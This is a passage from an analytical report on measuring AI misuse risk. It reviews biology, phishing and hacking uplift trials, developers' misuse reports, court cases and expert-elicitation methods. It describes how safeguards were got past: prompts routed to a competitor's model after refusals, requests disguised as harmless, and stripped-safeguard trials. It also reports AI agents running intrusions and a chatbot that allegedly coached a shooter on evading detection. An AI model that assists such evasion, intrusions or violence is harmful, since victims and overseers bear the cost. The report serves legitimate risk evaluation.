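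If everyone who requested materials had received correct advice and the 41% rate had held, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan may have been better in the laboratory. The published recount covers only the AI group. People with only the internet may have made the same mistakes just as often, and Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates. So the recount explains why the models helped so little, but it doesn't change the comparison between the groups.

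Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is reasonable, though better advice raises the success rate only if people follow it and can do the rest of the work.

Newer models also have weaknesses. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents by giving them the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asking what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The decisions came from drug discovery and genomics research and were probably harder than most of what a novice following an established method would face.

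### Novices at a computer

A study of computer-based tasks found far more uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several leading models raised accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4.

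On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, novices averaged 28% with AI and 5% without it. Experts who had the internet but no AI averaged 22%. Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because they had up to an hour and a half on most of the written tests, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

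This study assigned people to work with or without AI less rigorously than Active Site's trial did. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, gave nearly all of the many written answers. They alternated between working with and without AI, and they picked their tasks from a shared list. Another 47 people, who could program, did the coding tasks, and each typically did one task, either with or without AI. The design alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large, but the effect's exact size is uncertain.

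Both studies used leading models from about the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a difference in models can't explain why the studies disagree.

The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. On a written question, a novice can succeed by copying the model's answer. In the laboratory, they have to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough for the model to diagnose it, and carry out the advice correctly, repeatedly for weeks. The main laboratory outcome also required success at three tasks in a row, so a novice who gained a great deal on one could still fail because of another.

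One part of the computer study suggests that models help most with finding information. For a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave the human participants the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58% and those with AI scored 53%, which is no real difference. This is weak evidence because the task's instructions accidentally left out a required section. If the result holds, an attacker who already has the right document might gain less from a model than the headline figure implies.

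### Biases and their direction

A trial differs from a real attack in many ways, some of which make its estimate too high and some too low.

Active Site's participants were students paid by the hour. A terrorist might keep trying for a year after eight weeks of failure, which would raise the chance of success with or without AI. But the participants had an equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and no fear of arrest. Hong and colleagues left out the work of acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they set the steps as separate exercises. A completion rate of 5% to 7% therefore doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success. The comparison between groups is more informative, as long as motivation doesn't greatly change how much a model helps.

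Novices may also be the wrong people to study, since Righetti's estimates imply that people with a laboratory doctorate are the more likely attackers. Trained people also know which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. The experts in OpenAI's experiment gained more than the students, although the difference could be due to chance. If skilled people do benefit more, trials with novices will detect a dangerous model late. A commenter on *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a response to the Active Site trial, suggests recruiting groups of doctoral or postdoctoral researchers.

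Trials take so long that the models are out of date by the time the results appear. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and researchers were still arguing about the data in November. The trial therefore gives a baseline for mid-2025, and its authors warn against treating it as a worst case. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the work as models improve, which would let researchers measure the trend directly.

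Participants often used the models badly. In the computer study, some models scored higher alone than the novices using them did. On one molecular biology test, the model-only score was 49%, while the assisted novices averaged 25%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. It is reasonable to argue that the trial still measures what would actually happen in 2025, since real novices would use the models badly too. But people are getting more practice with AI, and an attacker who cared about the result might put more effort into learning to use it well.

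The studies treat safeguards differently. RAND's teams used public models that refused some requests, whereas Anthropic and Active Site removed the safeguards. A trial without safeguards measures how much AI helps someone who has got past them, so it overstates the help available to someone who can't. Safeguards may not be much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of AI-assisted participants in the computer study gave no indication of difficulty with them. But this figure comes from an analysis of participants' written comments, and people who didn't mention a difficulty may never have asked anything that the safeguards would block.

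Small samples are a problem even in otherwise well-run trials. If nobody succeeds in a comparison group of ten, at least four of the ten people with AI have to succeed for the difference to be significant on the test that Active Site used. Rubric scores contain more information than a pass or fail, so Anthropic's groups of 8 to 10 could reveal a large effect, but they couldn't measure its size precisely.

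Developers also test their own products. Anthropic chose the task and decided what to publish, although outside experts did the grading. A company benefits from finding its model safe, but it could also gain from a reputation for powerful models, so the direction of any bias is unclear. In this case, the result led Anthropic to add protections. The lack of trials at other developers may be a larger problem. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for the six other developers it compared, including OpenAI, whose 2024 experiment had tested a much older model. Active Site's trial was more independent, though its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

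### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement about these results concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words, such as keeping a steady hand with a pipette or recognising when a cell culture looks unhealthy. Sceptics of AI-enabled bioterrorism argue that this knowledge comes from years of practice alongside experts, so a model that only supplies text can't replace it. The Active Site result seems to support them. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI also came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

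Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, disagree, arguing that existing models can already guide a motivated user. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object to the concept of tacit knowledge because it lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that learning basic manual techniques takes days with supervision or weeks without it, learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to harm don't require it.

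Their evidence is that many people learn basic laboratory skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter an international competition in biological engineering each year. Most of these people had teachers, colleagues and working equipment, so these figures are weak evidence of whether someone could learn the skills alone and in secret.

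The Active Site data offer some support to both sides of the debate over whether tacit knowledge holds novices back. In the internet group, 55% of participants managed cell culture within eight weeks without a teacher or a chatbot, even though it was expected to be hard for novices because it depends on tacit knowledge. But 17 of the 29 people who had a workable cloning plan still failed, and 94% of all participants did not complete the core tasks.

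A trial could help separate the two explanations by including a third group that attempts a harmless task with a correct written plan and no AI. If most of the group succeeded, the main obstacle would be a lack of information, which models are getting better at supplying. If most failed, practical skill would matter more, and better advice from models would raise the success rate slowly.

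## Trials in phishing and hacking

Phishing is a fraud in which a message from a false sender persuades someone to open a link, give up a password or send money. Researchers can run most of such an attack on real people and replace only the end, by linking to a harmless page that explains the study. The share of people who click gives the probability of a click per message. Trials with harmless viruses do not get this close to the harm itself. Clicks also measure behaviour in the field, which *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) treats as separate from people's answers about what they would do with AI-written messages at work.

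### Click rates

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) emailed 101 people recruited around universities, who expected targeted marketing. One group received an old spam email, toned down until email programs accepted it, and 12% clicked the link. Human experts wrote the email for another group, and 54% clicked. An AI tool that researched each person and wrote them an individual email also got 54% to click, or 56% when a human could correct its work.

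The human experts achieved the same gain, from 12% to 54%, without AI, so the gap doesn't measure what AI contributed. *What AI Can’t Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email*, by KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, leaves out the experts and presents the two figures as the rates for traditional and AI-generated phishing. The AI tool's 54% is also imprecise because each group had about 25 people (the 95% interval runs from roughly 35% to 71%). Still, the models had improved since an earlier trial with 112 people, for which *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) reported click rates of 30–44% for GPT-4, 69–79% for a human method and 19–28% for generic phishing.

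Fraudsters often target older people. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to send AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, who each received one to three. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of about 4.5% per email across the 268 emails sent. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, so they may have been unusually careful. Nobody received a control message, so the trial gives a probability of clicking but doesn't measure the uplift from AI.

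Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university. Language models wrote personal messages based on what a web search found about each recipient, and 10.4% of the delivered messages led to a click. The paper's figure of 10.0% is the share of messages sent. Generic messages had a click rate of 3.7% when a model wrote them and 4.1% when a person did. A phishing researcher also wrote 100 personal messages, spending seven minutes on each, and these had a click rate of 24.2%.

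Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate, but their comparison groups differ. Only people with public information online could receive a personalised message, and most of the generic messages went to people without any. Among people with such information, 32 of 547 generic messages (5.9%) led to a click. The click rate for personalised messages was about 1.8 times as high, and some of this difference may be due to the messages' different topics.

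The models' messages were less than half as likely to be clicked as the human expert's. But the expert needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 messages, which got 24 clicks, while the models' 3,310 messages cost about three cents each and got 330 clicks. Most of the help to an attacker therefore comes from the number of attempts, which a click rate doesn't measure.

These rates probably understate how well a current attacker would do. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used small models that ran on their own hardware. The security company Hoxhunt found a very different trend, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. Hoxhunt's AI-written messages were 31% less effective than those of human experts in 2023 but 24% more effective by March 2025. Better models could explain the disagreement, though Hoxhunt also sells protection against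 phishing.

The scenario in a phishing message can affect click rates much more than who wrote it. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues sent 9,129 university employees messages written by either GPT-4 or a communications professional. The overall click rates were 12.2% and 10.9%, but the rates for individual scenarios ranged from under 5% to over 21%.

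| Trial | Recipients | AI-written messages | Comparison messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 54% | 12% adapted spam, 54% human experts |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 | 12.2% | 10.9% communications professional |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | 4.5% per email | None |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 10.4% personal, 3.7% generic | 24.2% personal, 4.1% generic |

Click rates for AI phishing vary, so an evaluator who needs one should look for a trial on people like the expected victims and take the uplift from a comparison within that trial.

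### From a click to a loss

Heiding and Lermen count everyone who clicked as compromised, but a click alone does not cause any loss. One person who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, had recently avoided losing money in a real scam because his bank declined the transaction.

The table below estimates how many of 10,000 personal AI-written messages would reach each stage from sending to loss. The click rate is the one Czybik and colleagues measured, and the other figures come from other sources or are assumptions.

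| Step | Rate | What remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message gets past the filters | 5% | 500 messages | Assumed, from ordinary phishing at another university |
| Recipient clicks | 10.4% | 52 people | Measured in this trial |
| Recipient enters a password or other data | 44% | 23 people | Assumed, from a trial at another university |
| Criminal takes money | 17% | 4 people | Assumed |
| Loss per victim | $136 | About $530 in total | Assumed, from an industry estimate |

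The filter rate and the 44% come from Bethany and colleagues, who recorded what people did after clicking. They also cite a study of real phishing sites in which at least 7.42% of visitors gave up their credentials and then suffered fraudulent transactions. The 17% is set so that multiplying it by the 44% gives about 7.42%. The $136 payoff comes from Heiding and colleagues.

On these assumptions, about 0.04% of the messages lead to a theft. Treating the click rate as the probability of harm would overestimate it by a factor of more than 250. Generic messages sent to the same people, with a click rate of 5.9% and the same later steps, would have produced about 2 victims and $300 in losses. The uplift from personalisation is therefore roughly 2 victims and $230 in losses per 10,000 messages.

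Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the assumed steps, since sampling error in the click rate is only about one percentage point either way. When Czybik and colleagues tested the German university's commercial filter on their attacks, it flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. If filters stop almost nothing, the number of victims rises from 4 to 78. The loss per victim is even less certain. According to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite, more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 each. That average covers many kinds of fraud, and people may be more likely to report large losses. Combining that average with the weaker filter would raise the total loss from $530 to about $2.6 million.

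The same kind of calculation can show whether phishing pays, which affects how many people attempt it. Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks bring in money, based on ordinary online marketing. On that assumption, fully automated phishing would net about $95 an hour more than the average Russian wage, and expert-written phishing $2 an hour less. These figures leave out the time needed to turn a click into money and the cost of building the tool. Replacing their 54% click rate with 10.4% reduces the $95 to about $11.

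### Help with hacking

Researchers can't let volunteers break into a real company, so they use practice ranges, which are networks of deliberately vulnerable computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial of this kind, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Half of the 157 participants had access to leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three simulated end-to-end attacks, each with a series of steps.

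The completion rate for the easiest attack was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices finished 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. The differences were generally not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to show whether they were real. Reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 38%, for example, takes about 100 people in each group, but RAND had fewer than 80 in each half of the trial before dividing them by skill.

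The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, so AI may mainly bring in new attackers rather than make existing ones better. Safeguards slowed people somewhat. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of this group needed three or more follow-ups.

A hacking contest showed the opposite pattern by skill. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports results from the training company Hack The Box, which compared 120 teams using AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions themselves, such as running commands) with 958 human-only teams. Teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The report doesn't describe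 random assignment, so teams that already knew how to use agents well may account for much of the difference. Neither source is strong enough to show which skill group gains more.

Newer agents may make the question less important. The RAND researchers gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Novices with a 2025 chatbot and up to eight hours had failed the harder challenges. The instructions to Claude Code contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

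The retest did not include new novices, so it doesn't directly measure uplift. But when an agent can do the whole task, a novice's chance of success depends mainly on whether they can install the agent and are willing to use it. The trial's small and uncertain estimates were therefore out of date by the time RAND published them in May 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AI Security Institute estimate that the length of security tasks AI can reliably complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would more than triple between the start of RAND's trial and its publication.

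### What practice ranges leave out

Most practice ranges have no live defenders. A participant can fail repeatedly without consequence, whereas a real company may notice an intrusion, disconnect the affected computers and repair the flaw. The success rate in a range is therefore closer to the probability of breaking into a neglected system than into a well-defended one. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, although these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

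AI can also help defenders, and a trial that tests only attackers can't measure this. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people with little experience of network data became significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that such a filter would be practical, because the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 15%. If defenders gain as much as attackers, the number of successful crimes might not rise, even though every attacker has become more capable.

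Participants in ranges also face no legal risk because they have permission to attack, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would commit a crime that could send them to prison. An evaluator can use the completion rate as evidence of how likely an attempt is to succeed, but not of how many attempts people would make.

Trials on a cyber range can also understate a criminal's chance of success, because they give participants a fixed target and a time limit. A criminal can try thousands of companies and needs only one with an old flaw. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%.

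### Which harms researchers can test this way

The method works best when the early steps of a crime are common and researchers can stop it before anyone gets hurt. Phishing fits well, and researchers could test fraudulent text messages or phone calls in much the same way. They can also measure the technical part of a hacking attack on computers they own.

Other frauds are harder to test because the deception itself is harmful. Heiding and Lermen warn that models can hold conversations over days or weeks to win a victim's trust before asking for money. A realistic trial would have to build a false friendship with someone and then reveal it, which could hurt the person even if they lost no money. Researchers can test whether a model keeps a conversation going, but they would have to estimate how often people then hand over their savings.

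An attack on a hospital or a power grid is harder to study in a trial. A replica of the computer systems can show whether someone could break in, but not how many patients would die or how quickly staff would restore service. For biological weapons, even the early steps are too dangerous to reproduce faithfully.

None of these trials can measure how many people would choose to commit the crime, because the researchers send the messages in a phishing trial and ask the participants to attack in a hacking trial. Evidence about intent and attempts has to come from what criminals have done with AI models.

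## Records of actual misuse

Developers' records of how people use deployed models could show how many act on a harmful answer and how many succeed. An evaluator would need this fraction:

execution likelihood ≈ harms that followed from harmful responses ÷ harmful responses given

AI-enabled harms are hard to count because someone has to link each crime to a conversation with an AI system. A fraud victim can't see what software wrote the message, and the developer who has a record of the request can't see the bank transfer that followed. Often the link emerges only when police obtain the offender's chat records.

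Developers keep many conversations, but they can count only the harmful responses they recognise. They miss answers to requests that looked like ordinary work, and they keep no content from some business customers, by agreement. Missing responses make the estimated fraction of harmful responses that lead to harm too high, while missing harms make it too low, so the overall estimate could be wrong in either direction.

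### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. One group sought help with a grant application for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The other two cases involved work on venoms and toxins that was presented largely as drug research.

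Anthropic's filters blocked the chikungunya requests and restricted the bird flu researcher to older, weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help. They let most of the toxin work through because they target known weapons that a novice might copy. Anthropic documents no harm from any of the five cases and does not claim that the scientists intended any.

The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't say how many conversations it searched, or how many biology conversations Claude had in total, so the record is zero documented harms out of an unknown number of conversations. The cases are good evidence that state-backed laboratories want these models and will evade restrictions to get them, but little evidence about the lone attackers in Righetti's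 estimates.

The same report documents real harm from hacking. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, and another intrusion exposed the data of about 200 organisations that were customers of a software company. Anthropic also describes a suspected Russian espionage group that stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

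The most complete count in the report comes from a fraud. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 messages per person. Anthropic doesn't report how much money the users lost, so an evaluator can't calculate the loss per message.

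The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code to carry out intrusions with little human help. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the attackers compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The paper gives no figure for losses or the number of conversations. The campaign shows that an attack run mostly by AI can succeed, but a single campaign that became known because it worked can't provide a success rate.

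Guru and colleagues also analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 used Claude to develop malware and 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in. The share of malware writers who went on to attack someone could be higher than the ratio of these counts, about one in ten, because an attacker may do the later steps without Claude, and malware can do damage without those steps.

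The 832 accounts are also a subset, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about them, and the total number of bans is not given. Guru and colleagues state that the risk scores assigned to each account don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Each score is a sum of components rather than a product, so a person who builds working malware can rank high without a known victim. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

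OpenAI's reports contain more about fraud. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men that was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". The main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, including claims that suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these claims, and scam workers who report to supervisors have reasons to exaggerate. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) has the same weakness. It describes a Cambodian network that may have contacted hundreds of targets. Its victims' total losses are unknown. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations for either operation.

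OpenAI's cases of covert propaganda suggest that the model's text often matters less than how people distribute it. Some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an elaborate campaign that seems to have reached relatively small audiences. An evaluator who scored only the text would have missed most of what determined how many people these campaigns reached.

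### Chat records in criminal cases

Police and courts start from a known harm and work back to the chatbot conversation. In August 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced Kim So-young, aged 20, to life imprisonment for murdering two men with drugged drinks. She said she had meant only to put them to sleep, but the court found that she had learned from ChatGPT and other platforms that the drugs could kill, according to The Korea Times' *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks* (2026). Financial News' *Can taking too many sleeping pills kill you?* (2026) reports that she also asked the chatbot about the likely punishment. Fortune (2026) reported that police did not allege the chatbot gave anything other than factual answers. The chat records are evidence of what she knew, but they don't show that she needed a chatbot to learn it.

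In Florida, Phoenix Ikner has pleaded not guilty to killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim* describes chat logs in which ChatGPT told him when the student union was busiest, and the shooting began within those hours. Three minutes before the shooting, he asked how to release the safety on a shotgun. The gunman fired a handgun, according to Martin's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026), so it is unclear whether that answer was useful. OpenAI says the chatbot gave facts that anyone could find online. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over the shooting.

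In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. Their complaint of 8 December alleges that ChatGPT engaged with her violent fantasies for more than a year, gave advice about firearms and coached her on avoiding detection. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) summarises the chat logs quoted in the complaint. OpenAI has confirmed that it removed one of her accounts in June 2025 and that a second stayed active, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

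No court has yet tested the claim that these answers contributed to the attack. Even if every quotation is accurate, the model's part will be hard to isolate, because American prosecutors say that a woman they have charged with conspiracy also advised Van Rootselaar for months.

Cases like these can show that a harm followed a conversation, but not how likely such a conversation is to be followed by harm, because they leave out everyone who asked the same thing and did no harm. Suppose ten attackers each asked a chatbot when a building would be busy, and ten million other people asked similar questions to avoid the queue. Only about one in a million of the people who asked would be an attacker, even though all ten attackers used a chatbot.

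### Who is missing from the records

A case appears in a developer's report only if the developer notices it and decides to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as the ways the company finds cases. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp, and might otherwise have found it later or never. Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, since skilled users can make each request look harmless. If so, developers' reports are most likely to leave out the people with the best chance of succeeding.

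Anthropic describes the misuse cases it publishes as the "most notable and novel" it has found, so published cases are probably more successful than the average case that developers detect.

Bans also cut short a developer's record of what a user does. Someone who loses an account while writing malware may give up or may finish the job with another company's model, and the first developer's record looks the same either way. At least some people continue after a ban. The platform behind the chikungunya requests regained access to Claude within days, and its developer set it up to use a competitor's model for prompts that Claude would refuse. Van Rootselaar used a second account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that malicious users increasingly combine several models, so each company may see only part of an operation.

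Using a model doesn't show that the person needed it. In one of OpenAI's cases, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. Had ChatGPT agreed, the case would have looked like a harm caused by AI, even though the model would have had almost no effect on whether the campaign took place.

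### What an absence of harm can show

If a developer followed up many harmful responses and found that no harm came of them, the silence would still be informative. Suppose each response has the same probability p of leading to harm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

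If 100 responses led to no harm, the upper limit on the true rate of harm is about 3%, and for a million responses it is about 3 in a million. If the true rate were higher, a record with no harm would be surprising.

Nobody can apply this to the biology cases, because the number of cases, n, is unknown. Counting all 35 research efforts as cases, and assuming that none ever leads to harm, gives an upper limit of about 8%, which is far too high to be useful. Most of the 35 were also ordinary science.

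The calculation assumes that the developer would learn of every harm. If the developer would notice only one in ten, the limit for a million responses rises to 30 in a million. The calculation also assumes that enough time has passed for any harm to occur, since a person may act on an answer a year later.

The assumption of independence causes more trouble, because a few users may cause nearly all the harm. Suppose a million harmful responses went to 10,000 people, 100 to each, and that one person in 100,000 is a professional fraudster who successfully uses every answer, while everyone else does nothing. The true rate is then 10 harms per million responses, more than three times the limit calculated by assuming independence. But there is a 90% chance that the 10,000 people include no fraudster and the developer sees no harm at all. The sample contains only 10,000 independent cases, one per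 person, so the correct limit is 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million responses.

Even a correct limit applies only while the mix of users stays the same, so it would no longer hold if word spread among criminals that a model was useful.

Even if every assumption holds, the limit is too loose for catastrophes. At a rate of 3 in a million, a model that gives 20 million harmful responses a year could cause up to 60 harms, which might be tolerable if they were small frauds but not if they were epidemics.

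### Incident databases and the data that would help

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI from many companies and countries, which makes it easier to find and compare cases and to notice new kinds of crime. But their entries often depend on the same few publications. For example, Resemble AI's *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* is a database entry that restates OpenAI's account of the Cambodian network. Treating the entry and OpenAI's report as separate evidence would count one investigation twice.

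Two separately compiled lists of misuse cases would be valuable because their overlap gives an estimate of how many cases both have missed. If police had a list of 40 AI-assisted frauds, a developer had a list of 50, and 10 cases were on both, the developer would have found a quarter of the police's cases. If its 50 cases are also a quarter of all cases, the total is about 200, and about 120 are on neither list. The estimate is too low if one list includes cases copied from the other, or if police and the developer tend to catch the same careless offenders.

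Only developers can supply the number of harmful responses, and they could publish it without releasing anyone's conversations. The most useful figure would come from having people check a random sample of all conversations, since automatic filters miss an unknown share of harmful responses. Developers could also state how many users received the harmful responses, how many accounts they banned in total and how they chose the cases they describe. To count the resulting harms, they would need help from police, banks and other platforms that learn what happened afterwards.

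In an invented example, a model has a billion conversations in a month. Reviewers check a million of them and find 50 harmful responses about fraud, which implies about 50,000 in the whole month. Investigators later trace 20 completed frauds to that month's harmful responses, and a comparison of separate lists suggests that they find one in five. That implies about 100 frauds from 50,000 responses, an execution likelihood of about 0.2%. Every number in this estimate is uncertain, but a critic could check each one.

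Measuring uplift would also require a comparison group. A developer could compare people whose requests its filter narrowly blocked with people whose requests it narrowly allowed, because the two groups should otherwise be similar. This could work for common frauds, but a developer that recognises a planned shooting or biological attack should intervene instead of waiting to record the outcome. Estimates for the most serious harms will therefore still depend heavily on expert judgement.

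## How structured expert elicitation works

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. The organisers decide the questions, the order of the steps and how to combine the answers before anyone gives an estimate. A critic can then trace how the experts' opinions became one number, which is rarely possible after an ordinary committee meeting. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, call informal methods unscientific and warn that expert judgement should not replace data that could be collected.

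Three widely used procedures are Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method (SHELF). The main alternative is Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

All structured elicitation methods need a precisely defined question, such as "Of 100 groups of five to ten people who spend three months sending false invoices to mid-sized companies with this model's help, how many will receive at least $10,000?"

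Even carefully worded questions can be ambiguous. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on and around Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of starfish. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but two still turned out to be ambiguous.

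### Delphi

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than a meeting would produce. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, identify four defining features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical average at the end. Without meeting, the experts fill in a questionnaire, receive a summary of everyone's answers, and may then revise their own.

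Suppose five experts answer the fraud question with 10, 15, 20, 30 and 75. The facilitator reports the median, 20, and shares each expert's reasons anonymously. The expert who answered 75 argues that a group with a model can write to thousands of companies and needs only one to pay. The expert who answered 10 believes most companies phone a supplier before paying into a new account. In the second round, the answers are 15, 20, 25, 30 and 50. If a third round changes almost nothing, the facilitator stops and reports the median, 25, as the panel's estimate.

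Many organisers send back only the averages, without the reasons. Rowe and Wright advise against this and recommend collecting reasons from every panelist, because two people can give the same number for quite different reasons.

### IDEA

The letters in IDEA stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research the question and answer it privately, see one another's answers under code names, discuss them, and then answer privately again. The organisers average the second set of answers. The experts don't have to agree, since the discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. Murray and colleagues chose this procedure for their models of AI risk.

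Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe how to ask for a quantity in four steps:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Because experts choose their own level of confidence, one person's range may be a 60% interval and another's a 90% interval. The organisers therefore rescale every range to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If S is the common level and C is the expert's stated confidence, then:

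new lower bound = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × S/C

new upper bound = best guess + (highest − best guess) × S/C

The table applies this to the second-round answers of the same five fraud experts, with S set to 80%.

| Expert | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Confidence | Rescaled range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 15 | 30 | 60% | 3 to 35 |
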